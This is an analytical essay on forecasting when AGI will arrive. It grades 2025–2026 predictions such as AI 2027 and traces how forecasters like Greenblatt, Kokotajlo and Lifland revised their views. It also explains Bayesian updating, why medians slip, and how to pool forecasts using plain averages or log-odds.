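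The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December could still prove correct. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by then implies a doubling time of about 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend of 210 days and much longer than the 135 days of 2025 (both measured at 50% success). Extending the 2025 trend would have given a forecast of 5.6 hours.

So these misses aren't independent. People who expected the faster trend to continue scored well on almost every question, while those who expected it to fade scored badly. Todd's scores are therefore strong evidence about that one judgment, but much weaker evidence about anyone's general forecasting skill.

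Todd's conclusion that company leaders were only a little too optimistic seems to conflict with AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades famous predictions about AI. In September, it listed five settled predictions, of which only one was a hit, AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. The website counts a late success as a miss, while Todd considers how late it was. By Amodei's account, AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code within about a year instead of six months. For estimating when AGI will arrive, the length of a delay is more useful than the fact that a forecast missed its deadline. The website also selects "the loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average.

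### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

*AI 2027* is a scenario containing dozens of dated predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got that figure by averaging over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues had more data and estimated 70–90%, depending on what they included and how they averaged it.

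The scenario reaches full coding automation around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. A pace somewhat below 100% doesn't count against the authors' own forecasts, because their medians at publication were somewhat later than the scenario's dates.

Individual predictions differed widely from the average. In the scenario, the leading AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Other developments are behind the scenario. The Chinese government hasn't yet merged its AI projects as predicted, and the largest error was on public concern about AI. A reader pointed out that AI improves at the same speed whether or not the public is worried. One author agreed that perhaps they should have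 left that prediction out, which would have raised the estimated pace.

The speedup that AI gives to AI research, the measure closest to AGI, also changed the most. In August, it was well behind the scenario, and further behind than the other measures. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that change may be real, but much of it must come from new information about a quantity that is hard to measure, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

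### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Benchmark accuracy in the 2025 survey gives little reason to favor one view of AGI timelines over another. People who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups scored about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

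*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the 2022 tournament described earlier and gives another reason for caution. Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming that nothing changes would be useless for AGI, where the question is whether something unprecedented will happen.

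Mathematics is the best case for taking benchmarks seriously, because rapid progress on a benchmark came shortly before AI solved famous open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, by December 2027, partly because benchmark problems have known answers and he suspected that original insight would be much harder. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November it proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

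In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January about what AI could do by the end of the year. She had given five about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%, so she expected five to come true. By mid-August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, and its mathematical results met the spirit of her prediction about a top journal paper. Counting those last two, four predictions had come true with more than four months left in the year.

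But AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra wasn't sure it could plan a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the largest milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

A forecaster who has predicted benchmarks well seems to deserve more trust about how AI will do at coding and mathematics next year. That record helps with AGI dates only as far as AI's skills in those areas carry over to messier work, and forecasters disagree about how far they do.

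### What a year without AGI tests

If 2027 ends without AGI, sceptics will probably say that events have vindicated them. Suppose one forecaster gave a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and another gave 20%. The sceptic gave a 98% chance to what happened, and her rival gave it 80%. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one view than under the other, is

0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2

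in the sceptic's favor. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should now favor the sceptic by 55% to 45%. If AGI does arrive, the factor is 0.20 ÷ 0.02 = 10 in favor of the other forecaster, and the same reader should favor her by 91% to 9%.

If the two forecasters repeat these numbers every year, it would take about 11 years without AGI for the evidence to favor the sceptic by 10 to 1. The arrival of AGI in any one year would be enough to favor the bold forecaster by that much.

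A year without AGI can still provide plenty of evidence about when AGI will arrive, as 2026 did, but only to people who said beforehand which developments they expected along the way.

### A worked update

Most forecasters are also unsure which of several stories about AI is true. Here is an invented forecaster who divides her credence between a fast world and a slow one:

| | Fast world | Slow world |
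|---|---|---|
| Her credence in this world | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 in this world | 60% | 5% |
| This world, and AGI arrives | 15% | 3.75% |
| This world, and AGI doesn't arrive | 10% | 71.25% |

Her forecast is 15% + 3.75%, or about 19%. If 2027 passes without AGI, only the last row is left, and her credence in the fast world becomes

10 ÷ (10 + 71.25) ≈ 12%

This halves her credence in the fast world. The change is bigger than in the previous example because a failed 60% forecast is stronger evidence against that world than a failed 20% one. If the yearly chance in each world stays the same, she should give AGI about a 12% chance in 2028.

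If AGI does arrive, her credence in the fast world rises to 15 ÷ 18.75 = 80%. She can work out both results today, and their average, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.19 × 80% + 0.81 × 12% ≈ 25%

which is what she believes already. The same holds for any set of possible observations: before she sees the evidence, her expected revision is zero. If she could predict that next year's news would raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

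Under this rule, a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should ask whether she is reacting too slowly, although a few such revisions in a row could be chance. The rule allows revisions to be large or frequent.

### Why medians slip

The zero-average rule applies to probabilities, not to median years. The forecaster in the first section of this report had a median of 2031 and gave a 47% chance to AGI by the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, she removes the 12% she gave to that year and rescales the remaining 88% to 100%. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 35 ÷ 88 ≈ 40%, and her median moves from 2031 to late 2033.

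She hasn't made a mistake or changed her mind, because she always thought there was an 88% chance of this. In the other 12% of cases AGI arrives, and her median jumps from years away to the present. Her median will therefore probably slip a little later in most years, even if her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Mocking AGI for always being a few years away is fair criticism of someone who was 95% sure of an early date, but not of someone who gave it 12%.

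New data can also increase uncertainty. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, an author at AI Futures Project answered that on average it should, but that the long right tail might leave the authors less confident if AI progress was slower than expected.

### How people have actually revised

Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability of full automation of AI research before 2029 and later raised it. In August 2025 he cut it from 25% to 15%. He had thought that companies might scale up reinforcement learning so successfully that AI could already do eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, but there were no very large jumps, even with GPT-5.

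By spring 2026 his estimate was just under 30%, or about 26% on his strictest definition. He gives several reasons in Redwood Research's account. Claude Opus 4.5 and then 4.6 beat his expectations, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training that year. He had also expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, but now thought it was around 20 times longer.

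The spring revision almost doubled his probability to 26%, which is nearly where he began. In terms of Bayes factors, he treated the evidence of 2025 as about 1.9 to 1 against early automation and the later evidence as about 2 to 1 in favor, neither of which is large. Because less time remained before the 2029 deadline, returning to nearly the same probability means he expected faster progress than before.

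Some of the movement in forecasts is noise. Greenblatt wrote that he had moved towards later dates in the previous week just by thinking about it more. Commenting on AI Futures Project's April update, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He still gives exact percentages because he suspects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make him slightly less accurate.

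Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved further. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write it. By January 2026 that median had slipped to December 2030 for AGI. Since then both men have moved earlier three times. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
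|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and new data |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | METR's findings at Anthropic |

In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

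A median should move slightly later in uneventful months, so three shifts to earlier dates in one year mean either that the evidence was strong each time or that the authors had reacted too weakly before. A reader of their August article made a related complaint, that the two men's predictions for TED-AI weren't getting closer although they had been looking at the same evidence for years. Lifland disputed how the reader measured the gap but admitted that the situation was "somewhat concerning". The November evidence brought their predictions much closer together.

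LEAP gives the best view of how a larger group revises, because the same people answered twice. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Forecasting Research Institute reports these average answers for people who took part both times:

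| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

On average, superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and nearly caught up with them, but individuals moved in both directions. Over the same nine months, 15% of the 264 experts and superforecasters went up by more than a full level and 11% went down by more than a level. Much of this movement is probably the kind of instability Greenblatt describes, so a change of a few points in one person's estimate isn't worth much attention. Also, the question was about AI's importance, so a panelist could change her answer without changing her date for AGI.

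### Moving a very small credence

The same evidence has very different effects on different starting points. To apply a Bayes factor, turn the credence into odds, multiply, and turn the result back into a probability:

| Credence before | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 99% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% | 99.8% |

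Evidence as strong as Greenblatt's spring update would move a forecaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. To reach 9%, she would have to multiply her odds by about 1,000, which would take ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength. If she says a single impressive result moved her from 1 in 10,000 to 10%, the most likely explanation is that she never believed the first number.

This is a reason to be careful about stating such numbers, not a criticism of changing one's mind. Anyone who really believes them has to disregard nearly all the evidence she will ever see.

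Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a failed forecast. When asked how likely a particular effort was to prove the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated." Claude later said its biggest error was ignoring that people are more likely to ask such a question when somebody may already have a proof. If they are 100 times more likely to ask it then, the question alone should have raised the estimate from 0.05% to nearly 5%.

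An upper bound can also hide a large revision. A forecaster who says that AGI by 2030 is "under 10%" can move from 0.1% to 9% without changing that statement. That revision takes a Bayes factor of about 100, which would move someone who started at 10% to over 90%. If weaker evidence, with a factor of 1.25, then moves her from 9% to 11%, she has to withdraw the bound, and readers may think that the weaker evidence changed her mind. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing their best guess along with the bound, or at least saying how far that guess has moved.

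### What the autumn of 2026 should have changed

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. On 5 November METR published its estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and on 20 November came the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Several well-known people then revised their forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano thinks AI could potentially take over within six to twelve months. (Christiano's "potentially" again leaves out the probability.)

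The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everybody. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus had been 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. Some Metaculus users hadn't updated their forecasts recently, so a current estimate would probably have been a bit earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

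Häggström, a mathematician, fears the result mainly because AI research draws on many of the same abilities. People had also named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign years in advance, so they did not pick an impressive example after the fact. Some reply that the problem must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who has long warned about superintelligence, answered that better ways of building AI may then also be easier to find than expected.

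Soares has a point, but a better objection is that success on proofs may not carry over to AI research. A computer can check a proof with little compute, and AI can keep trying until it succeeds. Greenblatt argued in the spring that much AI research is different, because testing an idea takes expensive experiments and choosing which idea to test takes judgment. A forecaster who agrees with him should revise their forecasts a lot for work that is easy to check, less for the automation of AI research, and less still for AGI as LEAP defines it.

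METR's findings bear more directly on AI research. In response to them, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, according to *Updates from METR report*. He updated only moderately towards the view that progress would then keep accelerating, even without more computing power, until it produced superintelligence.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a conditional statement about a trend, so it shouldn't go into a table of forecasts as her best guess.

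How far to revise a forecast in response to METR's findings depends on how reliable they are. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. If she thinks METR had a 60% chance of finding this much acceleration in a world where automation comes that soon, and a 20% chance otherwise, the Bayes factor is 3 and she should go to 56%. If she thinks METR could easily have got the same result by mistake, and raises the 20% to 40%, the factor is 1.5 and she should go to only 39%. Either view is defensible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence its investigators saw in confidence had several plausible interpretations, and that they and Anthropic's researchers are both very uncertain about it.

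Multiplying together separate factors for October's mathematics, METR and the Riemann hypothesis would also be a mistake, because all three partly reflect the fact that AI had improved faster than most people realised. Someone who had already accounted for that by late October should have found the November news less surprising and revised their forecast less.

One market price seems to have moved far too much. After a proof of a different Millennium Prize Problem, the price of a contract on whether someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which implies a Bayes factor of at least 19. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

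He had a similar complaint about the response to METR's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, and he asked what people had expected investigators inside Anthropic to report. If they expected roughly what METR found, he argued, they should have revised their forecasts before it was published. He thought superintelligence in 2027 deserved a substantial probability but that some people were now wrongly treating it as the baseline.

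The public revisions also give a skewed picture of how opinion has moved, because people who read METR's report and kept their forecasts mostly don't write about it. Tadepalli, who argued against the rush to revise, is an exception. LEAP could measure the shift better by asking the same people the same question again, but its AGI forecast dates from May.

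## Putting different forecasts on one scale

In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model could train its own successor without human involvement. That spring Ryan Greenblatt gave just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date. The milestones are very similar, but a model that follows a training method people have already worked out might meet Clark's and not Greenblatt's. So they probably do disagree about AI, though perhaps by less than the difference between their estimates.

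A few steps help to separate real disagreements from differences in wording:

1. Write down what has to happen for each forecast to come true. If one milestone includes the other, a person's probability for the harder one is a lower bound on their probability for the easier one.
2. Put both forecasts on the same date. A probability for 2028 is a lower bound for 2030 and an upper bound for 2027.
3. List the assumptions. If only one forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, adjust it or flag it.
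4. Mark each number as a best guess, a bound or a range.
5. Compare the numbers, and check when people gave them.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author. Greenblatt forecasts full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. TED-AI could also do AI research, and Greenblatt's date is later, so each author should give his milestone at least as high a probability as they gave TED-AI. Greenblatt's own probability is lower than all of theirs, and the differences in milestone and date can't explain why.

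The assumption of no slowdown might explain part of the gap. If the author who gave 35% saw a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028, their overall figure would be 0.8 × 35% = 28%, which is compatible with Greenblatt's. To reach a similar figure, the author who gave 65% would have to think such a slowdown more likely than not. Timing may explain the rest, because METR published its findings about Anthropic between the two forecasts.

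### Nine forecasts after matching

Italics mark a figure that comes from filling in between two published ones. An empty cell means that no honest conversion exists.

| Who, in 2026 | Milestone | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | TED-AI, if nobody slows AI down | 35–65% | At least 35% | At least 35% |
| Clark, May | Frontier model trains its successor | 30% | 60% | At least 60% |
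| Greenblatt, spring and later | Full automation of AI research | Under 30% | Just under 30% | About 50% |
| Hassabis, June | All human cognitive abilities | | | About 50% or more |
| Metaculus users, July | Main AGI question | Under 25% | *32%* | Just over 50% |
| Ord, early in the year | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of science | Under 10% | About 10% | About 20% |
| LEAP experts, May | LEAP's AGI | Under 20% | Under 20% | Under 20% |
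| Bouchard, January | AGI | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Kalshi traders, June | A company announces AGI | | | |

Demis Hassabis's "give or take a year" can be read in more than one way, so two of his cells are empty. Kalshi's prices concern a press release, and no formula converts them into a probability of AGI. Yarrow Bouchard's upper bound is for the end of 2035, so it also applies to every earlier year. The LEAP figure of 20% for 2039 is likewise an upper bound for earlier years, but a very loose one for 2027.

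Nobody should average a column of this table, because the rows concern different events.

### Filling in the missing years

Forecasters usually publish two or three points of their distribution, and readers often want a year in between. The simplest method assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. If the chance within T years is P, the chance within t years is

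1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

So a forecaster who gives 50% within seven years would give 1 − 0.5^(3/7) ≈ 26% within three. (A straight line would give 21%.) But she may not think the chance is the same each year. These three invented forecasters all give 50% within seven years:

| Within | Same chance every year | Peak in the second year | Slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 years | 26% | 34% | 12% |
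| 5 years | 39% | 45% | 29% |
| 7 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An early peak raises the three-year figure to 34%, and a slow start lowers it to 12%. The median alone isn't enough to tell these forecasts apart.

Toby Ord's account of Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution gives a chance to test the formula. Kokotajlo's median was about five years away, and Ord read off the probabilities by US presidential term:

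| TED-AI arrives by | Formula | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 34% | 28% |
| January 2033 | 62% | 63% |
| January 2037 | 78% | 76% |

The formula fits the later dates well but gives too high a probability for 2029. Although Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, he gave little probability to 2026, and a peak raises the cumulative probability only once it arrives. The formula also gives figures that are too high for Ord himself, since his median of 2038 would imply 16% within three years and 25% within five, while he gives 10% and 20%. So assuming a constant yearly chance may well produce figures that are too high for 2027 to 2030.

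Interpolating between two published points limits the possible error. Metaculus users gave 25% by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030, so their figure for the end of 2028 must lie between those two, and the interpolated estimate of 32% can be off by at most 18 percentage points.

Any estimate below a forecast's lowest published point is a guess. Spreading LEAP's 20% by 2039 evenly gave about 7% by the end of 2030, but the figure could be 15% if the probability peaks early, or less than 1% if it starts slowly. All three figures are consistent with LEAP's answers, but a precaution that is worth the money only above 2% would be justified in just the first two cases.

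### Combining a ceiling with best guesses

Suppose four people forecast the same milestone for the same date. A sceptic says "at most 0.01%", and the others say 10%, 30% and 60%. There are two common ways to combine such numbers.

The plain average is the sum of the four probabilities divided by four. It comes to 25% whether the sceptic's true estimate is 0.01% or zero, so using her upper bound in place of that estimate does not distort the average.

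The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the fourth root (because there are four forecasters) and turns the result back into a probability. With the sceptic at exactly 0.01%, this gives

(0.0001 × 0.111 × 0.429 × 1.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.052

or odds of about 1 to 19, which is a probability of 5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds comes to the same thing, so people also call this method log-odds averaging.

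| The sceptic's actual number | Plain average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 0.0001% | 25% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 0.000001% | 25% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Nobody asked her | 33% | 30% | 29% |

Each time the sceptic's estimate falls by a factor of 100, the pooled odds fall by a factor of about three. Anyone who enters her upper bound as her best guess will report a group estimate of 5%. Her upper bound shows only that the group estimate is at most 5%, and the real figure could be a tenth of that.

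Estimates of very small probabilities are imprecise. If Bouchard is right that the same gut feeling can produce numbers a factor of 100 apart, the gap between 4.9% and 1.6% could come entirely from how one person turns a feeling into a number. At the other extreme, David Patterson's "zero chance we won't" amounts to infinite odds, so including it would push the geometric mean to 100% whatever the other three had said.

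The plain average has the opposite weakness, because one high estimate can raise it a lot. In the example, the 60% estimate accounts for 15 of the average's 25 percentage points. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating their chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, so the plain average is about 1%, which would make the tickets well worth buying.

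### Which method predicts better

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the plain average and the geometric mean of the odds each give exactly the right answer in some situations. The plain average is right when each forecaster has worked out the probability under a different account of the world, only one account is true, and the accounts are equally likely. The geometric mean can be right when two forecasters have separate evidence and both overstate it, so that someone whose evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 reports 16 to 1. Forecasts of 30% and 80% combine to 55% with the plain average and 57% with the geometric mean, so people who pool ordinary forecasts can mostly ignore the choice of method.

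In tests on real questions, the geometric mean usually has a small advantage. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, pooled answers from more than 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics, and it beat both the plain average and the median. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the Brier scores were as follows (lower is better):

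| Method | Recent forecasts count for more | All forecasts count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Plain average | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method did. Two newer papers give less clear evidence on how the methods rank. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled 30 forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments and found that the median generally beat the plain average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) pooled repeated forecasts by an AI system and found that log-odds averaging didn't consistently beat plain averaging.

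The paper also proves that the Brier score of a plain average of forecasts is never worse than the average of the individual Brier scores. If two people say 20% and 60% and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Their pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The proof doesn't carry over to log-odds averaging.

We can learn little about AGI from these tests. When individual forecasts run from 10% to 90%, the two methods typically differ by three percentage points at most. They differ by 20 points in the example with the sceptic, but researchers have scored few questions like that.

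So the choice has to depend on the kind of disagreement, and for AGI the plain average seems the better default. Most forecasters have read the same public evidence but disagree about which account of it is right, for instance whether skill at coding carries over to messier work. This is close to the case where the plain average is exactly correct.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* used a simulation to make the best case for averaging log odds. The simulated experts all watched the same stream of news but stopped at different times. Averaging log odds did better because it gives more influence to extreme forecasts, which tended to come from the experts who had seen the most news. AGI forecasts don't follow this pattern. The people with the most private information work at AI companies and give probabilities like 60%, while the most extreme forecast by far on the log-odds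 scale is 0.01%, which comes from outsiders.

Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities for different periods that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, which could be AGI before 2029, AGI from 2029 to 2040, and AGI later or never. Three forecasters each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their probabilities gives a third for each period. Averaging their log odds gives 32.5% for each, or 97.5% in total, leaving 2.5% unassigned. The three figures can be scaled up to total 100%, but then the chance of AGI before 2029 depends on whether anybody asked about the other periods.

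Some researchers go further and push the pooled forecast away from 50%, which they call extremizing. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would turn 25% into 16%. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. There is little reason to extremize AGI forecasts, because the forecasters have mostly read the same reports.

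### Ord's case for a broad distribution

If nobody knows which account is right, it is natural to spread one's probability across several. Ord recommends roughly this. He thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

Ord's main argument against settling on a narrow range of years is that well-informed people from several fields have looked at the evidence and come to very different conclusions. A forecaster who chooses a narrow range must think it very unlikely that her peers see things more clearly than she does, although between two equally good judges that happens half the time. Ord adds that the best-known forecasters have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, and their curves overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. Ord thinks averaging the three would be reasonable.

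Ord draws practical conclusions from his own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan only for no eruption, even though experts find that outcome credible too. But a book takes about five years to have much influence, and Ord gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He therefore no longer thinks that short timelines rule out writing one. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after she allows for AI.

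One commenter accepted most of this but still thought most people should plan for short timelines, arguing that those futures are more dangerous, that fewer people are working on them, and that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. The commenter also expected work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, and thought the reverse was less true. For full automation of AI research, the commenter gave higher probabilities than Ord did, perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

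That difference in probability does a lot of the work. Compare a project that helps only if AI arrives within five years with one that helps only if it arrives later. On Ord's numbers the first has to do four times as much good when it helps (80 ÷ 20) to be worth choosing. On the commenter's numbers the two are level, and any extra leverage in the early years decides the matter. (The milestones differ, so this comparison is rough.)

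Ord is persuasive about how wide a distribution should be, but his argument is less helpful for choosing its median. A forecaster can put a 50% chance on AGI arriving within five years and still spread the other 50% over a century. His figures also date from early 2026, before most of that year's evidence for faster progress.

### When forecasters defer to each other

Taking other people's views into account, as Ord advises, makes an individual forecast better and a collection of forecasts harder to use.

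Suppose forecaster A thinks AGI by 2030 is 60% likely, while B and C each think it is 10% likely. The plain average is 27%. B and C then read A's work and each move halfway towards A's estimate, to 35%. The average rises to 43%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A's original estimate now has two thirds of the total weight instead of one third, because it also makes up half the weight in each of B's and C's new estimates.

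The commenter who replied to Ord tries to prevent this by publishing probabilities closer to their own independent view than to the one they hold after deferring to others. Deferring makes the commenter's distribution somewhat wider and its median later, but it also raises the chance of a very early arrival. If more forecasters published both versions, readers could pool the independent ones and treat the others as each forecaster's actual advice.

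It is hard to tell how many of these forecasts are independent. Kokotajlo set one of his inputs partly by deferring to Eli Lifland and Greenblatt. AI Futures Project gives a little weight to what company researchers predict, so pooling its forecasts with those of the companies counts some of the same views twice. Dwarkesh Patel reproduced a distribution that Benjamin Todd had used as an illustration and said it roughly matched his own uncertainty, with a median of 2032. Treating Todd and Patel as two separate forecasts would therefore mostly count the same distribution twice.

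Shared evidence causes the same problem without any deference. Say two forecasters both start at 10% and both end up at 25%:

| How they got there | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|
| Each found separate evidence | 50% |
| Both read the same report | 25% |

In the first case, each piece of evidence triples the odds, so together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. In the second, there is only one piece of evidence. For example, a dozen forecasters who revised their estimates after reading METR's November report are all relying on a single investigation.

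Multiplying the two forecasters' odds directly would give 10%, which is wrong in both cases. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that both forecasts already include the starting estimate of 10%, so multiplying the odds counts it twice.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters did as well as or better than the strongest single forecaster when combined using weights learned from past questions. Adding more forecasters to the pool didn't consistently help. Nobody can learn such weights for AGI because there are no past questions to learn from.

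### Scenarios instead of averages

Sarma and colleagues also worry that forecasters and AI companies could all be wrong together, because they move in the same social circles and share some incentives. In their RAND report, they advise policymakers to spend less effort on the exact probability and to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues would plan for AGI the same way, choosing scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans.

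They also suggest agreeing in advance on which developments would require a rethink. Two of their triggers are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first condition has arguably been met already, at least for the easily checked projects that Greenblatt had seen by March. The second probably hasn't, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's measured research in August.

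This is sensible advice for a government that can afford several plans at once, but it still relies on probabilities. Planners have limited budgets, and calling a scenario "plausible" is a probability judgment without a number. A ministry that prepares equally for AGI in 2028 and in 2050 has in effect given them equal weight. RAND also acknowledges that if AGI comes within one to four years, much of the preparation it recommends would have to happen far faster or would come too late.

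Carefully matching forecasts removes some of the disagreement, but people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, had August medians for the Automated Coder that were more than two years apart.

Sarma and colleagues trace what is left to disputes about whether current methods are enough, how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, and how quickly it would spread through the economy. Wiblin has a more detailed list of what kept long timelines possible in July. Together they come to roughly five questions, which don't affect every milestone equally:

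| Unsettled question | Forecasts that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| Can current methods produce abilities such as learning from very few examples? | Nearly all, especially TED-AI |
| Does training on tasks that a computer can check also improve messier work? | TED-AI and LEAP's AGI |
| Does automated research need the skills of the best researchers, or will huge numbers of fast, mediocre ones do? | Clark's and Greenblatt's |
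| Would a shortage of computing power hold automated researchers back? | TED-AI and Ord's milestone |
| How fast will companies adopt AI, and will governments let them? | LEAP's AGI, which has to be on sale |

On a more pessimistic view in the first dispute, current AI falls short of AGI and also can't invent the methods needed to reach it. People would then have to make the breakthrough themselves, and faster coding would help little. Wiblin named original insight as one ability AI might lack. In July he had not yet seen AI suddenly rethink a mathematical problem, as people occasionally do, and he said that seeing this would change his mind more than another proof found by patient search. The proofs AI produced in the autumn make it harder to argue that AI can't do original work in mathematics, but people still disagree about whether the same ability would let it find a new way to build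 AI.
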